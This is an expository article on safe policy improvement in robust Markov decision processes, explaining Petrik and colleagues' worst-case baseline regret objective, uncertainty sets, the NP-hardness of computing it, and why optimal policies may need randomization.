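# Minimizing worst-case regret against a baseline policy, and why it is NP-hard

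## Background: decision processes, uncertain models and hard problems

In sequential decision-making, safe policy improvement means using recorded data to find a better rule than the one an organisation already follows, called the baseline policy, without risking a worse one. The problem comes up in online marketing, inventory control and medicine, where an untested rule can cost money or do harm. Because data are scarce, any model of the environment built from them is partly wrong, and a rule that outperforms the baseline in the model may do worse in reality.

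In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) proposed choosing the rule with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, across all environments consistent with the data. They also proved that computing this rule exactly is NP-hard, which means roughly that no efficient method handles every case unless thousands of other seemingly intractable problems also have efficient methods. The proposal uses the theory of decision processes, and the hardness proof uses some basic complexity theory.

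### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set $X$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state $x$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(x,a)$, and moves to a next state drawn from a probability distribution $P(\cdot|x,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

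One of Petrik and colleagues' test problems places a website's customers on a grid with 12 columns and 3 rows, which makes 36 states. The column is the stage of the customer's interaction with the site, and the row stands for something like overall satisfaction. There are four actions (left, right, up, down). The reward depends only on the column and ranges from −3 to 5, with the 5 in the last column. Moves to the left or right fail with probability 0.9 in the first row and 0.2 and 0.3 in the other two, and after a failure the customer lands in a random column. Changing rows before heading right can therefore lead to more reward, even though the row doesn't affect the reward directly.

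A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomized policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, for example "right" with probability 0.7 and "up" with probability 0.3. All policies here are stationary, meaning they depend on the current state and not on the time or the history.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted sum of rewards, called the return:

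$$\rho(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(X_t,A_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\xi$ is a model (a full table of transition probabilities), $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops permanently after any given step. The notation includes both the policy and the model because the same policy has different returns in different models. Most of the difficulty later on is in deciding which model to use when comparing two policies.

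When the model is known, finding the best policy is easy. The grid has $4^{36}$ deterministic policies, about $5\times10^{21}$, but a standard method called policy iteration avoids trying them all. It starts from any policy and computes the value of each state, which is the return from that state onwards under that policy. Then, in every state, it switches to the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy is optimal among all policies, including randomized ones.

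### A model estimated from data

In practice the true transition probabilities $P^\star$ are unknown, but they can be estimated by counting transitions in the logged data. If the logs contain 100 uses of the action "right" in a particular cell, and 62 of them ended one column further on, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.62. Doing this for every state-action pair gives an estimated model $\hat P$. Petrik and colleagues take the rewards as known, so only the transitions are uncertain. The counts depend on the behavior policy, which is the policy that generated the data. Estimates for actions it seldom took in a given state are based on few samples.

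The error function $e(x,a)$ records how far off the estimate may be at each pair:

$$\|P^\star(\cdot|x,a)-\hat P(\cdot|x,a)\|_1\le e(x,a).$$

The left-hand side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. For example, the L1 distance between the distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is 0.2. The distance is at most 2, and it equals 2 only when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

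The error function can come from knowledge of the domain or from statistics. For the statistical route Petrik and colleagues give the bound

$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\,\log\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of samples of the pair, $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the logarithm is the natural one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this $e$ bounds the error at every pair simultaneously.

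The formula comes from adding up the chances of each possible estimation error. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of next states. For a fixed set, the chance that the observed frequency falls short of the true probability by $e/2$ or more is at most $\exp(-Ne^2/2)$. There are $2^{|X|}$ sets of next states and $|X||A|$ state-action pairs, so the chance that the L1 distance is $e$ or more for at least one pair is at most $|X||A|2^{|X|}\exp(-Ne^2/2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $e$ gives the bound.

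For the grid, with 36 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 32.9. The bound is then about 0.26 with 1,000 samples of a state-action pair and about 0.81 with 100. With 10 samples it is 2.57, which excludes no distribution because the L1 distance can't exceed 2. A pair needs at least 17 samples before the bound excludes any. Collecting 1,000 samples for each of the 144 pairs takes 144,000 recorded transitions, even for this small problem. About three quarters of the logarithm comes from the term $2^{|X|}$, so the number of samples each pair needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The number of pairs also grows with the number of states, so the total amount of data grows roughly with its square. The bound is conservative because it allows for a jump from any cell to any other. Someone who knows that only a few next states are possible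 can use a tighter bound.

### Uncertainty sets and safe policies

Collecting every model that respects the error function gives the uncertainty set:

$$\Xi=\{\xi:\ \|\xi(\cdot|x,a)-\hat P(\cdot|x,a)\|_1\le e(x,a)\ \text{ for all } x,a\}.$$

If the error function is valid, the true model $P^\star$ is somewhere in $\Xi$. Nothing in the data says where.

A policy $\pi$ is safe if its true return is at least that of the baseline policy $\pi_B$, or $\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ge\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)$. We can't check this directly because $P^\star$ is unknown. But if $\Xi$ contains $P^\star$, any policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every model in $\Xi$ is safe. Under the sampling bound, $\Xi$ contains $P^\star$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 2016 objective, the worst-case improvement over the baseline, builds on this observation.

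Worst cases are easier to discuss if we imagine an opponent, called nature in the literature. The decision-maker commits to a policy, and nature then picks the model in the uncertainty set that is worst for that policy. This is only a way of describing a minimum over the set, and it doesn't assume that customers or energy prices actually work against the company.

How much harm nature can do depends on whether its choices are linked. Uncertainty is rectangular if nature chooses the transitions of each state-action pair independently. The set $\Xi$ above is rectangular because it has a separate constraint for each pair. Uncertainty is coupled if one choice fixes the transitions of several pairs.

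An example adapted from Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows the difference. From a start state, two actions lead either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or to a bad state, which gives 0. Both states then lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is unknown and may be anything from 0 to 1. The uncertainty is coupled, so any change in $p$ that makes one action worse makes the other better. A policy that chooses each action with probability $1/2$ reaches the good state half the time for every value of $p$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ its return is always about 2.37.

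If the second action instead has its own unknown probability $q$, unrelated to $p$, the uncertainty is rectangular. Nature can then set both probabilities to 0, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. Each action on its own is as uncertain as before, but the guarantee is lost because the two probabilities are no longer linked.

(Terminology varies here. Many authors write "(s,a)-rectangular" for independence between state-action pairs and "s-rectangular" for independence between states only, which still allows links between the actions available in one state. Grand-Clément's example is s-rectangular in that vocabulary. Here it counts as coupled.)

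### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP is a decision process in which one judges a policy by its worst return over the uncertainty set. Solving it means finding

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\,\rho(\pi,\xi).$$

This formula has no baseline, and a policy with a high worst-case return is not necessarily safe in the sense above. The robust MDP matters here because it is the problem most similar to the 2016 one, and because it is tractable for rectangular sets.

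The reason is that nature's problem splits into a separate small problem for each state-action pair. Suppose the value of each next state is known. At a pair with an L1 bound of $e$, nature does the most damage by moving up to $e/2$ of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. That is up to about 0.4 of the probability when $e=0.81$ and about 0.13 when $e=0.26$. Since the choice at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at any other, policy iteration still works with this minimization added to each step. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write the L1 set as a short list of linear inequalities, which turns the minimization at each pair into a linear program, a type of problem with well-understood fast algorithms.

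An algorithm is considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. In 2016, Petrik and colleagues treated it as known that rectangular L1 robust MDPs have such an algorithm, citing a result on two-player games. Complete proofs for the exact problem are more recent. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) proved that robust policy iteration takes polynomial time for a broad class of rectangular sets, including L1 sets, as long as the discount factor is a fixed constant.

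Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, then proved a stronger result for L1 sets, which they describe as new. They showed that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Zhong and Ye have since sharpened the bound. The condition on the discount factor matters because, as Suilen and Pérez show, if $\gamma$ is part of the input and can approach 1, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games for which no polynomial-time algorithm has been found despite decades of work.

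### Decision problems, reductions and hardness

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer. Adding a threshold turns an optimization problem into a decision problem. For example, "what is the best worst-case return?" becomes "is there a policy whose worst-case return is at least 5?" A solution to the optimization problem also answers the decision problem, so if the decision problem is hard, the optimization problem is too.

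The standard hard decision problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Its input is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Petrik and colleagues use this one as an illustration:

$$(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\land(\lnot a\lor d\lor b).$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and every clause needs at least one true entry. Setting $b$ to true satisfies both clauses, so the answer is yes, and 12 of the 16 possible assignments work. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ assignments, and every known algorithm needs an exponential search on some formulas.

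If the answer to a SAT instance is yes, a satisfying assignment is a short proof that can be checked quickly. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have such proofs. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. SAT is NP-hard. To show that a new problem is also NP-hard, it is enough to translate SAT, or any other NP-hard problem, into it in polynomial time. This translation, called a reduction, must go from the old problem to the new one, so that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also give one for the old.

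Evaluating even a single policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty is coupled across states. Grand-Clément shows this, following Joel Goh and coauthors, by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state. The process starts in the home town, which has a reward of 1, and every other town has a reward of 0. There are no decisions to make. Nature chooses the probability of each road, and the probabilities must add up to 1 over the roads into each town as well as over the roads out of it. The condition on incoming roads couples the states.

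Nature lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home. The condition on incoming roads means the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of towns, and the return is lowest when every gap is exactly $n$. So the worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if the round trip exists, and is strictly higher if it does not. For six towns and $\gamma=0.9$, this threshold is about 2.13. An algorithm that could always determine whether the worst-case return equals the threshold or exceeds it would solve the road problem.

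The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. One example is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, since a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP translates into it.

Work on worst-case comparisons uses both labels, often for the same computation. The question "Is there a model in which the new policy falls short of the baseline by more than 2?" is like SAT, because one such model proves that the answer is yes. "Does the shortfall stay at 2 or below in every model?" is the same question with yes and no swapped, so a fast algorithm for either form would also answer the other. Petrik and colleagues use the first form and reduce from SAT. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the second and reduces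 from unsatisfiability.

Hardness of either kind concerns the worst instances. Assuming, as nearly all complexity theorists do, that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, no method for such a problem can be both exact and fast on every input. A particular instance may still be easy. SAT is the best-known example. Modern solvers routinely settle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables, because those formulas are very different from the ones the solvers fail on. A good approximation may also be easy to find even when an exact answer is hard. So after proving a series of hardness results about regret, Engelen and colleagues build a practical method that divides the uncertainty set into cells and computes a candidate policy for each.

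## Measuring improvement over the baseline in the same model

If the uncertainty set contains the true model, any policy that does at least as well as the baseline throughout the set is safe. Petrik and colleagues turn this observation into an optimization problem. They look for the largest number $\zeta$ for which some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\rho(\pi,\xi)\ge\rho(\pi_B,\xi)+\zeta\quad\text{for every }\xi\in\Xi.$$

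For a given policy, the largest $\zeta$ that works is the smallest difference between the two returns over the set. So the problem amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\,\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr).$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case improvement of $\pi$, and the maximum runs over all stationary policies, including randomized ones. The same $\xi$ appears in both returns, so $\pi$ and the baseline policy are compared in the same model.

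The paper's title mentions minimizing regret, while the formula maximizes improvement. These are the same problem with opposite signs, because baseline regret is the baseline's return minus the new policy's:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)=-\min_{\pi}\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\rho(\pi,\xi)\bigr).$$

A policy with a worst-case improvement of 3 has a worst-case baseline regret of −3. Regret can be negative here because it is measured against a policy that one hopes to beat. Regret is usually measured against the best available option, so it can't fall below zero.

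### Why the solution is safe

Let $\pi_S$ be a policy that attains the maximum. The baseline's improvement over itself is 0 in every model, so the maximum is at least 0. And if $P^\star\in\Xi$, the true model is one of those over which the minimum runs, so

$$\rho(\pi_S,P^\star)-\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)\;\ge\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi_S,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\;\ge\;0.$$

If the maximum is some positive $\zeta$, the same argument guarantees a true gain of at least $\zeta$. The argument does not depend on the shape of $\Xi$, so the guarantee holds for both rectangular and coupled sets.

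Whether minimizing regret yields a safe policy depends on the benchmark. Engelen and colleagues measure regret against the best policy in each model, which can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose there are two possible models and a single decision. The baseline returns 10 in the first model and 0 in the second, and the only alternative returns 9 in both. Choosing the alternative with probability 0.9 minimizes worst-case regret against the best policy, at 0.9. If the first model is true, this mixture returns 9.1, less than the baseline's 10. Under the 2016 objective, the baseline is optimal, because any use of the alternative loses something in the first model. Keeping the baseline avoids a possible loss of 1 but gives up a possible gain of 9.

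### Comparing the worst case with the best case

A simpler check, which Petrik and colleagues describe as the standard approach, is to compute a return that the new policy is almost sure to reach and compare it with a benchmark for the baseline. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) do this without a model in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They reweight each logged return by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than the policy that generated the data. They then compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return from the reweighted returns, and accept the policy only if the bound reaches a user-set threshold. In their experiments, the threshold is an estimate of the initial policy's return.

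Translated into uncertainty sets by Petrik and colleagues, the test becomes

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)\;\ge\;\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_B,\xi).$$

This is stricter than the original, which uses a single number as its benchmark instead of the highest return the baseline could plausibly have. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) point out in *CSPI-MT* that the 2015 test ignores the uncertainty in an estimated baseline value. If the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass. Taking the maximum over the set removes this risk and leads to more rejections.

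A policy that passes the translated test is safe whenever $\Xi$ contains the true model. For every $\xi$ in $\Xi$, the policy's return is at least its minimum over $\Xi$. Because the policy passes the test, that minimum is at least the baseline's maximum over $\Xi$, which is at least the baseline's return in $\xi$. So the policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline can't be negative.

The converse is false, because the minimum on the left and the maximum on the right may occur in different models. For example, the baseline's return equals itself in every model, but the baseline fails the test whenever its return varies across the uncertainty set, because its lowest return is then below its highest.

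The same thing happens in a related problem studied by Song and Marrero (2026) in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*. They recommend several actions in each state, for example several blood pressure treatments, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. They aim to limit how far the worst permitted choices can fall below the best policy in the same model. One of their bounds on this loss is the highest optimal return over the uncertainty set minus the lowest return that the recommendations allow.

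Suppose each state has only one available action. The true loss is then zero in every model, but the bound can still be positive because its two returns come from different models. Song and Marrero also give a tighter bound that uses the same transition probabilities for the recommended and optimal actions wherever they coincide. This bound correctly equals zero in the one-action problem.

### An example with an uncertain payoff

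Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a process of two states. In the first state, $x_0$, the transitions are certain. The baseline earns 0 there and the new policy earns 1. Both policies then enter a second state, $x_1$, where they take the same action. It pays either +10 or −10, depending on the model. (In the paper the payoffs are $\pm10/\gamma$, so that they are worth ±10 after one step of discounting.)

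| Payoff in $x_1$ | Baseline's return | New policy's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| −10 | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The separate test compares the new policy's lowest return, −9, with the baseline's highest, +10. The new policy fails by 19, even though no single model in the set produces both returns. In every model, the new policy's return is exactly 1 higher than the baseline's, so its worst-case improvement is 1 and the 2016 objective selects it.

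With payoffs of $\pm K$, the new policy's lowest return is $1-K$ and the baseline's highest return is $K$. The new policy therefore fails the separate test whenever $K$ exceeds 1/2. It fails by $2K-1$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases, while its true advantage stays at 1. The forgone gain can also be arbitrarily large. If the new policy earns $g$ in $x_0$ instead of 1, it fails whenever $K$ exceeds $g/2$, and an organisation that relies on the separate test gives up a guaranteed gain of $g$.

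More data would eventually help, but it might take a lot more. Suppose the estimated model gives the two payoffs equal probability, with an L1 error bound of $e$. The true probability of the good payoff is then between $(1-e)/2$ and $(1+e)/2$, so the baseline's return is between $-10e$ and $10e$. The new policy passes once $1-10e\ge10e$, or $e\le0.05$. With four states (counting the two payoffs as end states), two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling bound from the background section requires about 6,300 observations of the uncertain transition, or about 630,000 if the payoffs are ±100. The joint comparison needs none of these observations, because what happens in $x_1$ doesn't affect the difference in returns.

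The cancellation depends on both policies taking the same action in $x_1$. Suppose the new policy takes a different action there, whose reward is also ±10 but varies independently of the first action's reward. Under rectangular uncertainty, a single model can give the baseline +10 and the new policy −10. The worst-case improvement is $1-10-10=-19$, the same as in the separate comparison, and rejecting the new policy is now correct.

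Engelen and colleagues prove this in general for rectangular sets. If two policies have no uncertain state-action pair in common, nature can optimize against each one separately, and the joint and separate comparisons agree. So the 2016 objective is more lenient only about uncertainty that the two policies share. (The shared pairs are also what makes it hard to compute.)

Statisticians have found a similar cancellation without a model of transitions. Cho and colleagues study rules that treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff, and they put the lower confidence bound on the difference in value between two rules instead of on the new rule's value. If the old cutoff is 0.5 and the new one is 0.6, only people with scores between the two get a different treatment. Everyone else contributes zero to the estimated difference, so the noise in their outcomes doesn't affect it. *Policy Learning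 with Abstention* (2025) uses a similar bound for rules that may abstain on some cases, which also add nothing to the difference because the baseline decides them.

### The accept-or-reject procedure

The advantage of the separate test is that it leads to a fast algorithm, which Petrik and colleagues describe. The algorithm first solves the robust MDP to find the policy $\pi_0$ with the highest worst-case return. It then computes the baseline's highest return over the set, using the same pair-by-pair method but maximizing over the set instead of minimizing. If the worst-case return of $\pi_0$ is greater than the baseline's highest return, the algorithm deploys $\pi_0$. Otherwise it keeps the baseline. Every step is tractable for rectangular L1 sets.

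What the procedure maximizes is a lower bound on the 2016 objective. Write $L(\pi)$ for the lowest return of a policy $\pi$ over the set, and $H_B$ for the baseline's highest. For any policy $\pi$ and any model $\xi$ in the set,

$$\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-H_B,$$

because the first term on the left is at least $L(\pi)$ and the second is at most $H_B$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\xi$, so the inequality still holds after minimizing the left-hand side over $\xi$. Maximizing both sides over $\pi$ then gives

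$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}L(\pi)-H_B.$$

The procedure accepts $\pi_0$ exactly when the right-hand side is positive. In the ±10 example, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is −19, so the procedure rejects $\pi_0$. The output is always safe, because it is either a policy that passed the test or the baseline itself. Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound on performance loss for this procedure as for their own objective, so examples like the one above are needed to show that the two differ.

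A second weakness is that the search for $\pi_0$ ignores the baseline. The baseline's term on the right of the formula doesn't involve $\pi$, so it matters only at the final decision. The same three researchers had discussed this in a 2015 manuscript, *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh 2018, the date on the current copy). It considers a process with two unconnected parts, each equally likely to be the starting point. The estimated model is accurate for one part and poor for the other. Intuitively, one should optimize the first part and keep the baseline in the second.

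For example, suppose the baseline returns 5 in the well-understood part, where the best policy returns 7. In the other part, suppose the baseline returns between 0 and 10, depending on the model, and some alternative returns 1 for certain. The robust MDP's solution uses the alternative in the second part, because 1 is better than the baseline's worst case of 0. The resulting policy returns $(7+1)/2=4$. The baseline's highest return is $(5+10)/2=7.5$, so the procedure rejects the new policy and keeps the baseline in both parts.

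The rejection is correct because the new policy trails the baseline by 3.5 in at least one model. But solving the robust MDP produced a poor candidate. A policy that takes the best actions in the first part and follows the baseline in the second gains $(7-5)/2=1$ over the baseline in every model. Optimizing the 2016 objective gives this policy.

### The 2015 version and the known baseline return

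Chow and colleagues present four methods, ordered so that the computation gets harder and the results less conservative. The first three assume that the baseline's true return, $\rho(\pi_B,P^\star)$, is known, so a candidate only has to beat this one number. Chow and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the logs usually come from the baseline and are often large enough to estimate its return accurately.

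The first method solves an ordinary MDP after subtracting a penalty of $\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(x,a)$ from each reward, where $R_{\max}$ is a bound on the size of the rewards. The adjusted return is a valid lower bound on the true return, but often a very weak one. For the 36-state grid from the background section, with $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,000 samples of every state-action pair, no reward is above 5, but the penalty is more than 11 per step, which lowers the infinite-horizon return by more than 110. Returns in that problem lie between −50 and 50, so every adjusted return is below the baseline's lowest possible return, and no candidate can pass.

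The second method is the accept-or-reject procedure with the known return as the benchmark. The third maximizes the return in the estimated model subject to a safety constraint. Its policy is awkward to deploy because it depends on the state of a simulator that has to run alongside the real system.

Knowing the baseline's return doesn't remove the mismatch, as Chow and colleagues recognise. They still judge the new policy by its worst model and the baseline by the true one. In the ±10 example, suppose the payoff in $x_1$ is really +10. The known baseline return is then 10, and the new policy fails because its worst case is −9. If the payoff is really −10, the baseline return is −10 and the new policy passes. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases. The known return is also evidence about the model, since in this example it reveals the true payoff, but the three methods don't use it to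 shrink the uncertainty set.

The fourth method is the joint objective, which needs the baseline policy but not its return. The 2015 paper only remarks that the problem could be NP-hard in general, and its experiment uses a heuristic based on value iteration. The 2016 paper focuses on this objective and proves that the problem is NP-hard. It also no longer assumes that the baseline's return is known, so its version of the accept-or-reject procedure uses the baseline's highest return over the set.

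### What a confidence level does to the word "safe"

Everything so far assumes that $\Xi$ contains $P^\star$. Petrik and colleagues state this as an assumption about the error function, and if it holds, $\pi_S$ is certain to be safe. When the error function comes from samples, both the assumption and the safety guarantee hold only with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This probability is over possible datasets. The environment and the true return of every policy are fixed, but a different batch of logs would have produced a different uncertainty set. With $\delta=0.05$, if 1,000 organisations each collected their own data and applied the method, we would expect at most 50 to get a set that excludes the true model. Some of those 50 would still, by luck, deploy a better policy than their baseline, but the theorem does not bound the loss for the others.

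"Safe" has two meanings in this literature. Here, a policy is safe if it does at least as well as the baseline in the true environment. Thomas and colleagues use the word to describe our belief given the data, and say explicitly that it doesn't describe the policy itself. Under their usage, more data could make a safe policy unsafe even though neither the policy nor the environment has changed.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) also relaxes the requirement, using approximate safety. The new policy may fall short of the baseline, but by no more than a tolerance $\zeta$, and this must hold with confidence $1-\delta$. Here $\zeta$ is a permitted loss, whereas in the 2016 definition it is a guaranteed gain.

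When the uncertainty set contains the true model, the guarantee covers all policies at once, so one can search through any number of them using the same data. Thomas and colleagues test policies individually, so they can't do this. If they tested two candidates on the same data, each with an error probability of $\delta$, the chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as $2\delta$, and a real search involves far more than two. They therefore use a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. The uncertainty set avoids this split, but it has to bound the error at every state-action pair simultaneously, which is partly why it needs so many samples.

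An organisation that repeats the whole process every month, collecting new data and updating its policy, takes a new risk of $\delta$ with each update. Thomas and colleagues first gave the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds as at most $2\delta$ (or 1, if that is smaller). *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 0.5 after ten rounds and 1 after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything. The probabilities add in the same way for uncertainty sets.

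Reducing $\delta$ increases the sampling bound only slightly, because the bound depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. For the 36-state grid, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the error function only about 3% larger, and the total risk over ten rounds is then at most 0.05.

The actual error rate may also be far below $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5% in three test problems, and observed no errors in two and a rate below 0.6% in the third. Those figures are for their own tests, but the sampling bound for uncertainty sets is also conservative.

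The return is an average over starting states, so a safe policy can still be worse for customers who start in a particular state, as long as others gain enough. Song and Marrero impose their loss limit separately at every starting state, which rules this out.

$\delta$ accounts only for sampling error. If the recorded state leaves out something that affects the transitions, or if customers behave differently next year, the true process may lie outside the set no matter how many samples were used to build it. Thomas and colleagues give the same warning about their method, and note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because user behaviour drifts.

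## What the best policies look like

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Under the 2016 objective, the best policy may instead need to choose between actions at random. Petrik and colleagues show this with a process that has a single uncertain transition.

### Mixing two actions

The process starts in a state $x_1$ with two actions. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 2 and ends the process. Action $a_1$ has an uncertain outcome. In model $\xi_2$ it gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while in model $\xi_1$ it leads to a second state with a choice between rewards of 2 and 3. There is no discounting. The baseline policy takes $a_1$ and, if it reaches the second state, chooses the reward of 2.

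Any sensible new policy collects 3 in the second state, which leaves the choice in $x_1$.

| Choice in $x_1$ | Return in $\xi_1$ | Return in $\xi_2$ | Improvement in $\xi_1$ | Improvement in $\xi_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

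Each action helps in one model and gains nothing in the other, so neither guarantees an improvement on its own. A policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $p$ improves on the baseline by $p$ in $\xi_1$ and by $1-p$ in $\xi_2$. The guaranteed improvement is the smaller of these, which is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/2.

The example proves Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper. The theorem says that no constant $c$ satisfies

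$$\max_{\pi\ \text{randomized}}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\;\le\;c\cdot\max_{\pi\ \text{deterministic}}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)$$

in every problem. Here the inequality would read $1/2\le c\cdot 0$. The theorem is about ratios. The absolute loss from avoiding randomization is 1/2 in this example, and it grows in proportion to the payoffs.

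Only one state-action pair is uncertain, so the uncertainty is rectangular. If we judged policies by their worst-case return instead, $a_2$ alone would be best, with a guaranteed 2, and any use of $a_1$ would lower the guarantee. Grand-Clément shows that rectangular robust MDPs never need mixing. Write $q_\xi(x,a)$ for the immediate reward of action $a$ plus the discounted value of the next state, with the values of the next states held fixed. Nature picks the transitions of each action separately, so

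$$\min_{\xi}\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,q_\xi(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,\min_{\xi}q_\xi(x,a)\le\max_a\min_{\xi}q_\xi(x,a).$$

The worst case of a mixture of actions is the average of the actions' worst cases. An average can't exceed its largest term, so some single action does at least as well as the mixture.

This argument fails once we subtract the baseline's return. The return of $a_2$ is certain, but its improvement over the baseline is uncertain because the baseline takes $a_1$. Nature must choose $\xi_1$, where the baseline does well, to eliminate the improvement of $a_2$, and $\xi_2$ to eliminate the improvement of $a_1$, so it can't do both. The comparison with the baseline links two actions that the uncertainty set treats as independent, so mixing helps for the same reason as in the coupled example of the background section.

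The guarantee of 1/2 applies to the expected return. If an online shop used this policy and $\xi_1$ were true, the half of its customers who got $a_1$ would each bring in 1 more than before, and the other half would bring in the same as before.

Randomized policies can be hard to use in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it would be difficult to explain to doctors why a random number generator makes part of the decision. Some work, such as *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), therefore considers only deterministic policies. Under the 2016 objective, this restriction can eliminate the entire guaranteed gain, as it does here.

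### Policies that learn

The 2016 paper searches only stationary policies, which can't adapt to observations about the model. Suppose the process above restarts after every payoff, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the only possible models. Mixing equally in every round guarantees a total improvement of $0.5\times10=5$.

A policy with memory can take $a_1$ in the first round, see which model is true, and take the better action from then on. In $\xi_1$ it gains 1 in every round, totaling 10. In $\xi_2$ it gains nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, totaling 9. So it guarantees 9, compared with 5 for the best stationary policy. If the probability of reaching the second state could be anything between 0 and 1, one observation would reveal much less, and the advantage would be smaller.

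Researchers already knew of this effect for coupled sets. In the background section's example with $p$ and $1-p$, Grand-Clément shows that if $p$ must be exactly 0 or 1, a policy that learns from its first move guarantees about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, also note that dependent uncertainties require policies that use the history. When the objective includes a baseline, even a rectangular set can require such policies.

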